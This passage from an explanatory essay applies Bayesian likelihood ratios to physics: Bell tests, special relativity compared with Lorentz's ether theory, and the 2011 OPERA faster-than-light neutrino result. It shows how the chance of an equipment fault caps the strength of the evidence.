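A thousand trials should therefore produce about 46 bits, or a ratio of about 10¹⁴ to 1. A design with three particles, called GHZ, yields 0.208 bits per trial, about four and a half times as much. Quantum mechanics predicts its results with certainty, and some physicists had claimed that a single run would refute local realism. Van Dam and colleagues showed that it would not, because a local realist can choose a theory that gives every possible outcome some probability. They also checked the physicist David Mermin's remark that a million runs of another design would be "more than enough". A million runs would provide about 19,150 bits, as much evidence against local realism as 19,150 tails in a row against a fair coin.

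Bits per trial are also a better measure than the number of standard deviations. Zhang, Glancy and Knill (2011), in *Asymptotically optimal data analysis for rejecting local realism*, discuss a 1998 experiment that reported a violation of local realism by 30 standard deviations. They show that such figures can exaggerate the evidence, partly because the normal curve is unreliable so far from its centre, and do not allow a fair comparison between experiments with different designs. Their own method remains valid even if earlier trials influence later ones.

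The calculation needs no weights for the different local realist theories, because it uses the one that does best. It still doesn't give the probability of quantum mechanics, because a theory outside the class, in which distant particles do affect each other, could make the same predictions as quantum mechanics and so have the same likelihood. For special relativity, the closest equivalents to the class of local realist theories are frameworks such as the Standard-Model Extension. It has a finite number of terms at each level of complexity, but no highest level, and a future theory might not fit into it.

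### What "true" means for a theory without gravity

The probability of special relativity also depends on which claim someone has in mind. The theory describes space and time where gravity is negligible, and general relativity is needed where it is not. The two ytterbium clocks show that gravity matters even in ordinary laboratories. The German clock runs faster because it is higher in the Earth's gravitational field. To compare the clocks, the physicists had to correct for a difference of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, some 1,500 times the uncertainty of their final result. Special relativity, taken as a complete theory of clocks on the Earth's surface, would fail this test far more badly than the stationary ether did in 1887.

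Physicists usually defend a narrower claim called local Lorentz invariance. Lucchesi, Visco and Peron (2025) state it in *Testing Local Lorentz Invariance with Laser Tracking*: in a small laboratory in free fall, where the effects of gravity disappear, the outcome of any non-gravitational experiment should not depend on the laboratory's velocity. This may be exactly true, but some theories of quantum gravity predict small violations. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* considers models in which space is a fine lattice and the speed of high-energy light depends slightly on its direction relative to the lattice. If one of these models is correct, special relativity is an extremely good approximation.

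A physicist could consistently give special relativity almost no chance of being a complete theory of space and time, a 70% chance of holding exactly in small falling laboratories, and a more than 99.9999% chance of correctly predicting the next particle-accelerator experiment. A single probability for the theory hides these differences. A likelihood ratio makes them easier to notice because both hypotheses have to predict something definite. But it cannot distinguish an exact theory from a close enough approximation. The clock data are almost equally probable whether α is 0 or 10⁻¹⁵, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and any preference for zero has to come from the prior.

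### Comparing relativity with evolution

Likelihood ratios don't show which of two unrelated theories is more secure, because the size of a ratio depends heavily on the rival theory. If special relativity has a ratio of 10⁸⁷ and biologists calculated one of 10¹⁰⁰ for the common ancestry of living things, it wouldn't follow that evolution is more secure. A stationary ether with the Earth moving through it at 60 km per second, twice the orbital speed, predicts a shift of 1.6 fringes. With normal errors of 0.02 fringe, the 1887 result favours special relativity over this rival by about 10¹³⁹⁰ to 1. This ratio is larger because the rival fits the result worse, so it doesn't make special relativity more secure.

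The amount of data has a similar effect. Running a Bell test for twice as long doubles the expected number of bits against local realism but provides no evidence against rivals that are not local realist theories. A biologist with millions of letters of DNA can obtain a larger ratio than a physicist with a few dozen fringe readings, even if their theories are equally likely to survive the next century.

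In the debate published in 1962, Barnard made the related objection that two probabilities are not necessarily comparable if they assume different lists of alternatives. Dennis Lindley replied that a probability of one third means the same thing in both cases and that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard answered that Lindley could do so only if he knew that the right hypothesis was on each list. Nobody knows this for theories as broad as relativity and evolution. Ranking them would require the odds of each against its own catch-all, so the physicist and the biologist would both have to guess how well an unknown theory could explain their evidence.

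## Special relativity against Lorentz's ether theory

Lorentz's theory keeps the stationary ether but predicts the same result as special relativity in every experiment. The evidence against the older ether theories therefore doesn't count against his. In its final form, published in 1915, the theory has one true state of rest, the ether's, and one true time. Moving objects shrink and moving clocks slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), as in special relativity, but the cause is their motion through the ether, which alters the forces that hold objects together.

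Suppose a spaceship travels through the ether at 60% of the speed of light, which makes the factor 0.8. It carries a forward-pointing rod that was 300,000 km long at rest, a distance light covers in one second. The rod has shrunk to 0.8 of that length. Light sent from the rear gains on the front end at only 40% of its usual speed, so it takes 0.8/0.4 = 2 seconds to reach it. On the return trip the rear end moves towards the light, which takes 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 seconds. The round trip lasts 2.5 seconds of true time, but the ship's slow clock records only 2. The crew's rulers have shrunk too, so they think the rod still has its full length and calculate that light covered 600,000 km in 2 seconds, which is its usual speed.

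To time the outward trip alone, the crew need a second clock at the front. The standard way to synchronise the clocks assumes that light takes equally long in both directions. If the light leaves when the rear clock reads zero, the crew set the front clock to 1 second when it arrives. But 2 seconds of true time have passed, so the rear clock, which runs slow, reads 1.6 seconds, and the front clock is 0.6 seconds behind it. Because their clocks are out of step, the crew will also find that rods at rest in the ether are short and that clocks there run slow. In Lorentz's theory the crew are wrong about this, but no measurement can show it.

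Shrinking rods and slow clocks are not enough to completely hide the ship's motion through the ether. Balashov and Janssen, in *Presentism and Relativity*, consider what would happen if the crew synchronised their clocks with bullets instead of light. Under Newton's mechanics, identical guns at the two ends would fire bullets at the same speed relative to the ship. Bullets would therefore synchronise the clocks correctly, and the disagreement with light signals would reveal the motion. To prevent this, Lorentz had to in effect replace Newton's mechanics with Einstein's, by assuming that the laws governing all matter are Lorentz invariant, which means they take the same form for the crew, using their own rods and clocks, as for someone at rest in the ether.

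With that assumption, the two theories make the same predictions. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest made this point in a 1912 lecture in Leiden, quoted in *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013), and *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) describes the theories as equivalent for every conceivable experiment. Lorentz agreed that the predictions match and thought the choice between the theories was a matter of taste, but he believed in the ether until his death in 1928.

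### A ratio of 1 for any amount of data

If two theories give every possible result the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always exactly 1. A thousand independent experiments give a ratio of 1¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 1, or zero bits of evidence, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose that, before seeing any data, Clara thinks Einstein's theory is 1,000 times as probable as Lorentz's, while Tom thinks they are equally probable. After the Michelson-Morley experiment and every later test, Clara's odds are still 1,000 to 1 and Tom's are still 1 to 1. If these were the only two theories, Clara would still be 99.9% sure of Einstein's theory and Tom 50% sure.

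Their percentages can change if they consider a third theory. Suppose they add the older stationary ether theory, which has no contraction or slow clocks, and both initially think it as probable as Einstein's theory. They then learn the 1887 result and use 1,000 as the Bayes factor against the older theory, the cautious value that allows for the Sun's unknown motion.

| | Einstein | Lorentz | Older stationary ether |
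| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clara before | 49.98% | 0.05% | 49.98% |
| Clara after | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tom before | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tom after | 49.98% | 49.98% | 0.05% |

Clara and Tom both become more confident in Einstein's theory, but all of the increase comes from probability that the older ether theory loses. Further experiments could bring Tom closer to 50% but never past it, because any result that supports Einstein's theory supports Lorentz's equally. An argument that moves Tom past 50% would have to rest on something other than a difference in predictions.

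### Whether Einstein's theory needs fewer assumptions

The usual reason for rejecting Lorentz's ether is that Einstein's theory works without it, but probability theory alone doesn't determine which theory is more probable. Lorentz's theory combines the claim that all laws are Lorentz invariant with the claim that one frame of reference (one state of motion from which to measure) is truly at rest. Special relativity, as most people understand it, combines the same first claim with the claim that no frame is truly at rest. "Rain and wind tomorrow" can't be more probable than "rain tomorrow" because it adds a claim. Both theories add a claim to the one they share, so the same rule implies only that neither is more probable than the shared claim.

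The ether's unknown velocity doesn't count against Lorentz's theory either. The theory predicts the data equally well at every velocity, so averaging over velocities doesn't change its likelihood, and the Bayes factor is also exactly 1.

The two theories' assumptions are hard to count. Lorentz can make separate assumptions about rods, clocks and simultaneity, or the single assumption that all laws are Lorentz invariant. Besides his two postulates, Einstein must assume that space and time are the same everywhere and in every direction.

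A preference for theories with fewer undetectable things therefore has to enter through the theory prior. Norton (2025), in *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*, defends such a preference without using probabilities. He calls an assumption that still needs support an "inductive debt", and points out that Lorentz's preferred frame is one that, on Lorentz's own account, no measurement could ever support. This is a good reason not to believe in the ether, but a weaker reason to believe that there is no preferred frame, because no measurement could establish that either. Someone could accept that all laws are Lorentz invariant without deciding whether there is a preferred frame.

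### A coincidence between different forces

A more serious weakness of Lorentz's theory is that nothing in its Newtonian space and time requires different kinds of matter to obey Lorentz invariant laws. Lorentz invariance first seemed peculiar to electromagnetism, but the laws governing the forces inside atomic nuclei turned out to have it too. Balashov and Janssen call this agreement an unexplained coincidence in Lorentz's theory. Hermann Minkowski's 1908 version of special relativity explains it by combining space and time into four-dimensional spacetime. All the laws are Lorentz invariant because all physical processes take place in that spacetime.

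They illustrate the point with Cyrano de Bergerac, the long-nosed hero of the play. As he turns, the nose in his silhouette grows and then shrinks. Solid objects normally change their outline when they turn, so nobody looks for a force stretching the nose. In Minkowski's spacetime, the contraction of a moving rod is equally normal and needs no special force.

Einstein opened his 1905 paper with a related argument. Moving a magnet past a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil past the magnet. Lorentz's theory explains the two cases differently, depending on which object is moving through the ether, but the explanations happen to give the same answer.

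Janssen calls this kind of reasoning a common-origin inference. Norton compares it with explaining a blackout. If the lights go out across a whole city at once, a power cut is a better explanation than everyone happening to switch off their lights at the same moment.

This looks like a comparison of likelihoods, and we can turn it into one by making the hypotheses less specific. Suppose the bare ether hypothesis is only that space and time are Newtonian and that one frame is truly at rest. Suppose also that, under this hypothesis, each of the three forces other than gravity independently has a one in ten chance of being Lorentz invariant. The chance that all three are Lorentz invariant is then one in 1,000. In Minkowski's spacetime, all three are certain to be, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favour of special relativity.

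Lorentz's full theory assumes that all forces are Lorentz invariant, so it predicts this invariance with certainty, as Minkowski's spacetime does, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The factor of 1,000 now appears in the prior. If Minkowski's spacetime and the bare ether hypothesis start at even odds, Lorentz's full theory has a thousandth of the bare hypothesis's prior probability, so the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against it. The posterior odds are the same whether we count the coincidence in the likelihood ratio for the bare hypothesis or in the prior for the full theory, but we must not count it twice.

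Clara might have arrived at her prior odds this way. Tom could reply that the three forces are not independent. If all matter consists of disturbances in a single ether, the forces might share a symmetry because of it. *The classical ether-drift experiments* mentions the possibility that Lorentz invariance is "emergent" and reflects some underlying ether. If either all three forces are Lorentz invariant or none are, and the chance that they all are is still one in ten, the ratio drops from 1,000 to 10. If such an ether had to make them Lorentz invariant, the ratio drops to 1.

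Norton rejects this approach. He thinks probabilities of this kind either express somebody's prejudices or hide evidence that we should assess directly. The one in ten above is indeed invented. Norton relies instead on what he takes to be a fact, that measured lengths and times reflect the true ones. But Lorentz denied this for anyone moving through the ether, so Norton's argument won't persuade people who share Lorentz's view. The calculation at least shows that Clara and Tom disagree about how easily the forces could have had different symmetries.

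Philosophers also disagree about the direction of explanation. Harvey Brown has challenged the view that special relativity improved on Lorentz's theory by replacing his explanations in terms of forces. Janssen (2008) defends that view in *Drawing the Line Between Kinematics and Dynamics in Special Relativity*. Duerr and Wolf (2025) note in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints* that Janssen no longer regards the spacetime explanation as causal. This weakens the comparison with a power cut, which causes the lights to go out. Duerr and Wolf think a common-origin inference can justify working on a hypothesis but not believing it.

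Balashov and Janssen admit that their argument isn't "iron-clad", but they consider it as strong as the argument for Darwinian evolution over special creation. The comparison is a good one, provided that the creationist's theory has been adjusted to predict everything that evolution does. With that restriction, it explains why most physicists are closer to Clara than to Tom.

### The path to general relativity

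Special relativity also led to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In that theory, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, an idea that is unlikely to have occurred to someone who kept Newton's space and time.

This success is hard to express as a likelihood. Neither special relativity nor Lorentz's theory predicted that a theory of curved spacetime would work, so neither gives its success a definite probability. We could assume that true theories are more likely than false ones to lead to good new theories, but false theories have done so too. Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824 with a book that treated heat as an indestructible substance, caloric, which does not exist.

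*General Ether Theory* accepts that the lack of a comparable theory of gravity with a preferred frame was once a fair objection to the ether, and proposes such a theory. If the theory works, it shows that an ether is compatible with gravity. But Einstein's approach still produced a theory of gravity first, which was an excellent reason to work on spacetime and is a modest reason to give the spacetime view a higher prior.

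### Modern defenders of a preferred frame

Most philosophers who now defend Lorentz do so because of their views about time. Presentists hold that only the present exists. If they are right, there must be a fact about what is happening on Pluto now, but special relativity allows no such fact, since observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Craig argues in *The vindication of Lorentz* that tense is real, meaning that past, present and future are objectively different, and concludes that a Lorentzian theory must be correct. He also has theological reasons for wanting a preferred frame. The philosopher Henri Bergson had defended absolute simultaneity in front of Einstein at a 1922 meeting in Paris, which Craig (2016) discusses in *Bergson Was Right about Relativity (well, partly)!*. Crisp (2007) claims more cautiously in *Presentism, Eternalism and Relativity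 Physics* that the argument from relativity against presentism is inconclusive.

These are arguments about the theory prior, just like the arguments from simplicity. Someone who is 90% sure of presentism, and thinks it requires a preferred frame, must start with odds of at least 9 to 1 in favour of a preferred frame. The coincidence between the forces can lower those odds, but experiments that both theories predict equally well cannot. If the odds start at exactly 9 to 1 and the presentist accepts Clara's factor of 1,000, which Craig would presumably reject, the odds become about 110 to 1 in favour of Einstein, and presentism becomes improbable too.

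Craig also looks for a preferred frame in cosmology, where some models based on general relativity have a single cosmic time for the whole universe. Balashov and Janssen reply that this time is uniform only in idealised models, and that it comes from how matter happens to be spread out rather than from the laws of physics.

Quantum mechanics provides a different motive for considering Lorentz's theory. Bell tests rule out local realism, and one response is that measuring a particle instantly affects another far away. "Instantly" is ambiguous without a preferred frame, and Bell took the Lorentzian view seriously for this reason. According to Balashov and Janssen, most experts expect quantum mechanics to be revised rather than relativity.

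*Old and new ether-drift experiments* examines whether experiments could detect each observer's motion relative to a preferred frame. Such a frame would differ from Lorentz's, which is undetectable. A theory with a detectable frame makes different predictions from special relativity, so data such as the ytterbium clock comparison can give it a likelihood ratio other than 1.

### Whether the two theories are fully equivalent

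The philosopher Pablo Acuña accepts that the two theories make the same predictions but argues that evidence from other parts of physics can still favour Einstein's. Lorentz's ether was a medium that carried light as a wave, which fitted badly with early quantum physics, in which light is emitted and absorbed in packets. The likelihood ratio of 1 applies to what the theories predict about space, time and motion. A version of Lorentz's theory that also describes what the ether is made of or how it carries light can fit the evidence less well than special relativity. Modern defenders can avoid most of this evidence by giving up the medium and keeping only the preferred frame.

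*Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical* goes to the other extreme, arguing that Einstein and Lorentz used words such as "length" and "velocity" for different quantities. Lorentz corrected the measurements made by moving observers and Einstein did not, but they agreed on the values of both the corrected and uncorrected quantities. *Does special relativity theory tell us anything new about space and time?* reaches a similar conclusion. If this is right, asking for the odds between the theories makes no more sense than asking for the odds between a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit. This is a reasonable view of the physics, but it doesn't address whether one frame's time is the time in which things really come into existence, which is what Craig cares about.

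### What to report

A likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 doesn't mean that each theory has a 50% chance of being true. Clara accepts the ratio and is still nearly certain of Einstein's theory. A report should also specify whether the ratio is 1 for the data so far or for any possible data. An interferometer that shook too much to detect a shift of 0.4 fringe would have given a ratio close to 1 between special relativity and the older stationary ether theory, but a steadier one could settle the matter. A better instrument can't distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's, so a reader who wants to choose between them has to weigh the arguments about coincidence, simplicity and time.

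If someone says "I am 99.9999% sure of special relativity", it is unclear whether they mean only that the laws of physics are Lorentz invariant, which experiments strongly support, or also that there is no preferred frame, which experiments cannot test separately. Tom could be 99.9999% sure of the first claim and only 50% sure of the second, and still design the same particle accelerator as Clara.

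## The faster-than-light neutrino report of 2011

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of physicists, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel slightly faster than light, which special relativity forbids. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. A simple calculation from the team's data gives a likelihood ratio of about 66 million to 1 against relativity. But a badly connected cable had upset the timing, and the neutrinos were travelling no faster than light. The calculation is arithmetically correct but doesn't allow for the possibility of an equipment fault.

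### Sixty nanoseconds early

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of neutrinos through 730 km of rock to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The OPERA detector there was meant mainly to study how neutrinos change from one type into another, but it could also time their journey, which would take light about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that 16,111 detected neutrinos had arrived an average of 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which made them about 25 parts per million faster than light.

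The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic error, from known imperfections in the equipment and its calibration, was 7.4. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives a combined error of 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was 6.0 sigma from the speed of light.

The physicists had been careful. They knew the distance to within 20 cm, and their position measurements were precise enough to show that an earthquake in 2009 had moved the laboratory by 7 cm. The German metrology institute had checked the link between the clocks at the two sites. The team also did not look at the final result until it had finished the calibrations, so nobody could adjust them to get a preferred answer.

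The fault was in the last stretch of the timing system, where a GPS receiver on the surface sent a pulse every millisecond down 8.3 km of optical fibre to the detector's master clock. The team had measured the delay along this path in 2006, confirmed it in 2007 and corrected for it ever since. They had listed the fibre's standard error as 1 nanosecond. When they measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. A loose connection was letting through too little light, so the electronics registered each pulse late. The master clock therefore lagged, and the neutrinos' recorded arrival times were too early.

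The master clock's oscillator also ran fast by about one part in eight million. This made some arrivals look up to 74 nanoseconds too late, which hid part of the loose cable's effect. Correcting both faults changed the average for one set of 20 neutrinos from 62.1 nanoseconds early to 1.9 nanoseconds late, with a standard error of 3.7 nanoseconds.

Other detectors at Gran Sasso settled the matter. According to CERN's updated page, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the ICARUS experiment announced in March 2012 that it had timed seven neutrinos from the same beam with its own timing system. All seven had travelled at a speed consistent with that of light. By June, new measurements from ICARUS, OPERA, Borexino and LVD were also consistent with the speed of light.

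### How to get 66 million to 1

Someone might consider only two hypotheses: that neutrinos travel at the speed of light, or that they travel at some other speed. Their mass should slow them slightly, but by far too little for OPERA to detect. With normal errors, a 6-sigma deviation from the speed of light gives a best-fit likelihood ratio of exp(6²/2), or about 66 million, in favour of some other speed. Under this comparison, a physicist who had been 99.9999% sure that neutrinos cannot travel faster than light would now have to give odds of 66 to 1 that they can.

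An earlier experiment with high-energy neutrinos had already limited any difference from the speed of light to 40 parts per million. If every speed within that range was equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor is still about 8 million, so the adjustable speed is not the main problem.

Using the reciprocal of a p-value as a likelihood ratio is a mistake that produces even larger numbers. One contributor to an internet forum imagined a five-sigma signal for faster-than-light neutrinos and gave it a likelihood ratio of 3.5 million, which is the reciprocal of the one-sided p-value. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* gives that p-value as 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. But a p-value also includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed, which don't enter a likelihood ratio. With normal errors, even a rival theory that predicted the measured value exactly would have a ratio of only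 exp(5²/2), about 270,000.

A p-value can also suggest the wrong conclusion, because it doesn't take into account what the rival theory predicts. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives an example in which physicists count particle collisions. The standard theory predicts 1 and a new theory predicts 10. They observe 10, which is 5.2 sigma from the standard theory's prediction, and the likelihood ratio is 10¹⁰ × exp(−9), or about 1.2 million, in favour of the new theory. They then run the experiment for ten times as long, which raises the predictions to 10 and 100, and observe 31. This is 5.3 sigma from the standard theory's prediction, yet the ratio is now about 120 million in favour of the standard theory, because a count of 31 is improbable under that theory but far less probable under the new one.

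### Adding the possibility of a fault

A more realistic calculation uses the probability of a report like OPERA's if relativity is right. Chance alone would give an honest team with working equipment a six-sigma early arrival only about once in a billion attempts, but an unnoticed fault could easily produce one. Let e be the probability that, if relativity is right, a fault leads the team to make such a report. The probability of the report under relativity is then at least e. Its probability if neutrinos are faster than light is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio against relativity cannot exceed 1/e.

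If e is one in a thousand, the largest possible ratio is 1,000, or 30 decibels instead of the 78 in the naive calculation. More precise measurements with the same equipment would not raise this limit. The ratio could be somewhat higher for a theory that had predicted 60 nanoseconds in advance, because a fault might have produced any of a wide range of errors, but the rival theory in 2011 predicted only that neutrinos travel faster than light.

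The posterior probability follows easily. As long as the prior probability of faster-than-light neutrinos is much smaller than e, the posterior is at most about the prior divided by e. For a prior of one in a million:

| Chance of a fault producing such a report | Largest likelihood ratio | Probability that neutrinos outrun light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
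| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 in 2 |

In the third row, the report makes faster-than-light neutrinos a thousand times more probable, so it is strong evidence for them. It is equally strong evidence for a fault, which was much more probable to begin with and ends up at 99.9%. Someone with these priors should have been nearly certain in September 2011 that the experiment had a fault, even without knowing what it was.

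Nobody can calculate e. The team's error table doesn't supply it, because the table covers only the errors the team had thought of, at roughly the sizes the team estimated. Lyons reports that the physicist Bob Cousins suggested calculating how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma. For OPERA, it would have to be 10.0 nanoseconds instead of 7.4, an increase of about a third. To bring the result down to two sigma, it would have to be four times the team's estimate. Such calculations help to check whether an estimate was slightly too optimistic, but they do not help much with a loose connector, which added an error 73 times as large as the team had allowed for the fibre.

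Physicists usually demand five sigma before claiming a discovery. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the rule to searches for new particles in the 1960s and objects that a single threshold doesn't account for how extraordinary a claim is. Lyons proposes three sigma for a process that the accepted theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos.

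A higher threshold would not have helped much in this case. If OPERA had kept collecting neutrinos until the statistical error was negligible, only the 7.4-nanosecond systematic error would have remained, and the same loose cable would have produced an 8.2-sigma result. Lyons says that allowing for uncertain systematic errors directly is far better than raising the threshold for every experiment.

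### What repeating an experiment can add

The team's first repeat of the measurement did not expose the fault. In the original data, each pulse of neutrinos lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and the physicists could not tell when in the pulse a particular neutrino had set out, so they compared the shape of the outgoing pulses with the pattern of arrivals over three years. An error in their understanding of that shape could have created a false shift of 60 nanoseconds. In October and November 2011 CERN therefore sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, separated by 524 nanoseconds. OPERA timed 20 neutrinos individually, and all of them arrived early, by an average of 62.1 nanoseconds.

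The second run was a real test, because the result could have disappeared. But Strassler (2011), in *OPERA*, pointed out that both runs used the same distance measurement and the same time calibrations, so a mistake in either would affect both runs. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault came from the long pulses and half from everything else. Ruling out the first half raises the cap from 1,000 to 2,000. Someone who treated the runs as independent would have multiplied the two caps of 1,000 and got a million.

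Likelihood ratios from independent experiments can be multiplied. If two laboratories each have a one in a thousand chance of a fault that makes neutrinos look too fast, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both are misled is one in a million. Their combined likelihood ratio is then capped at a million, and a third such laboratory raises the cap to a billion. The cap would be higher still if all three found the same excess speed, because unrelated faults would seldom produce errors of the same size.

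Even a small risk shared by all the laboratories limits the cap, however many laboratories there are. If one ten-thousandth of the one-in-a-thousand risk comes from a shared source, such as a mistake in the GPS software they all use, the cap can't exceed 10,000,000.

 If a tenth of the risk is shared, the limit is 10,000, and two laboratories already come close to it.

Shared faults can even make further agreement weaken the evidence for a claim. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider witnesses at a police identity parade. Each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the parade is biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Three witnesses who all pick the suspect give a likelihood ratio of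 about 15 in favour of guilt, but ten give a ratio of only 1.4. Witnesses at a fair parade often make mistakes, so if ten all agree, the parade is more likely to have been biased. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

OPERA's 20 early neutrinos were not evidence for faster-than-light travel over a slow clock, because either would have made all 20 appear early. The seven neutrinos at ICARUS could be used to separate the two explanations, despite their small number, because ICARUS had its own timing. If OPERA had been right, ICARUS would have needed a fault of its own that made its neutrinos appear to arrive about 60 nanoseconds later than they did.

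### How people stated their confidence

Few of the people involved gave a probability. In CERN's original press release, OPERA's spokesperson Antonio Ereditato called the result a complete surprise and said that months of checks had not found an instrumental explanation. Dario Autiero, who presented it, said "we place great confidence in our results" and looked forward to comparing them with other experiments. We can't tell from either statement how likely they thought it was that neutrinos travel faster than light, because a physicist can be confident of having done every check properly and still expect somebody to find a mistake. After the correction, CERN's research director Sergio Bertolucci said the final result was "what we all expected deep down".

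Others took six sigma at face value. *What if Superluminal Neutrinos Exist but not Higgs Bosons?* (2012) states that this level of confidence "makes it a certainty", although it adds that the OPERA scientists wanted confirmation. *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) is more careful and calls the conclusion reliable provided that nobody can find an error in the experiment, but nearly all of the uncertainty was about whether there was such an error.

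In an online discussion, *Particles break light-speed limit?* (2011), Yudkowsky offered to bet up to a total of $20,000, at 99 to 1, that nobody would turn out to be able to send information faster than light. He said he thought he was less likely to be wrong than these odds imply. But he expected that anyone willing to bet against him at 999 to 1 would probably also accept 99 to 1, so he saw no reason to offer longer odds.

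The offer was much clearer than "great confidence", and he would have lost money if he was wrong. Still, it gave only a lower limit on his confidence. A reader could infer that he put his chance of being wrong below 1%, but not whether he put it at one in a thousand or one in a billion. He also said he would pay $20,000 to find out that he was that wrong, so losing the bet would have hurt him less than the sum suggests.

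The people who accepted such bets revealed even less about their beliefs. One of them staked £1 against Yudkowsky's £99, having already made a 98 to 2 bet with their father that faster-than-light signals were impossible. If that bet was also in pounds, they would gain £2 and lose £1 if relativity held, and gain £99 and lose £98 if it didn't. They would make £1 either way, so they had reason to accept Yudkowsky's bet whatever they believed about neutrinos.

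The bet was also about signals faster than the constant c in the equations of physics, not about OPERA's measurement. If something in apparently empty space slowed light but not neutrinos, the measurement could have been right and Yudkowsky would still not have had to pay. Another participant gave a 10% chance that physicists would accept the result within three years, arguing that a preferred frame would allow fast neutrinos without letting anyone send messages into the past. That 10% and Yudkowsky's figure of under 1% were therefore estimates of different things.

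### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander had described the general problem before the OPERA announcement, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. A statistical model might give an election candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The remaining one in a billion is the chance of losing if the model is right. The model is far more likely than that to be wrong, because of a programming error or a confused assumption. Someone who is 99% sure the model is right, and would otherwise consider the election a toss-up, should give the candidate about a 99.5% chance.

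OPERA's six-sigma figure likewise held only if the argument behind it was sound, which required the error table to be complete. Here e is the chance that the table was incomplete in a way that mattered.

Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist, who calculated the odds that God created the living cell as 10^4,478,296 to 1. The number is the supposed improbability of 60,000 proteins coming together by chance in the right combinations. Alexander thinks the arithmetic may well be correct. But the creationist wrongly assumed that a cell must either assemble itself at random in one go or have a designer, and did not allow for the possibility that this assumption was false. Even a 99% chance that the argument was sound would have limited the shift in the odds to a factor of about 100.

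Sensible arguments have the same limit. Before CERN started its largest accelerator, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. Others replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without destroying it, and put the risk at less than one in 10²⁰. This argument had a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the accelerator might stay inside. Physicists closed the gap with an argument based on white dwarf stars, but Alexander says nobody should have trusted the simple version to one part in 10²⁰.

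Some very small probabilities are still accurate. A ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning, and doubts about the lottery hardly change that, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other. When an argument fails, the probability goes back to what it would have been without the argument, which is 50% for the election and still one in a billion for the lottery ticket.

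The cap also applies to evidence for relativity. If there was a one in a thousand chance that a fault hid the shift Michelson and Morley expected, their experiment alone gives relativity a likelihood ratio of at most about 1,000 over the stationary ether, not 10⁸⁷. The combined evidence against that ether is far stronger because it comes from several kinds of experiment.

### Whether any theory could survive this way

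The estimate of e, the chance of a fault, has to be roughly the same whether it is made before or after the result comes in, and similar for experiments that agree with relativity. Otherwise, a defender of relativity could dismiss any unwelcome result as a probable fault. Someone who waits to hear what OPERA measured before deciding that its equipment was 99% likely to mislead has used the result twice, once to set e and again to calculate the likelihood ratio.

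With e fixed, a few independent experiments are enough to overturn a well-supported theory. If three laboratories with separate equipment, each with a one in a thousand chance of a fault, had confirmed OPERA's original finding, their combined likelihood ratio could have reached a billion. A physicist who started at a million to 1 against faster-than-light neutrinos would then have had to give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour.

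Physicists could also test whether a fault had caused the early arrivals. Strassler noted that most mistakes in the timing or the distance would make all neutrinos early by the same amount, whatever their energy. A real effect would probably vary with energy. Neutrinos detected from a supernova in 1987 had roughly a thousandth of the energy of those in CERN's beam, and their speed matched that of light to within two parts in a billion. If they had been as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years before the light. For both measurements to be right, speed would have to depend strongly on energy, and the variation might show up within OPERA's own data.

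Adam and colleagues had tested whether the early arrival depended on energy. Their more energetic neutrinos arrived 13.4 nanoseconds earlier than the less energetic ones, with an error of 26.5 nanoseconds. A fault that affected all energies equally would produce no difference, and the measured difference is only half a sigma from zero, so the best-fit likelihood ratio in favour of an energy effect is only 1.1. Checking the cable was quicker than collecting more data, which could have made this test decisive.

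The objection does succeed against people with extreme priors. Someone who gives faster-than-light neutrinos a chance of one in 10⁵⁰ would need 17 completely independent laboratories to report them, each with a one in a thousand chance of a fault, before thinking such neutrinos more likely than not to exist. If the laboratories shared any realistic risk of the same fault, no number of them would be enough. But that prior comes from an argument, based on a century of experiments and a theory that fits them, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in that argument is surely greater than one in 10⁵⁰.

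## General relativity against an adjusted Newtonian gravity

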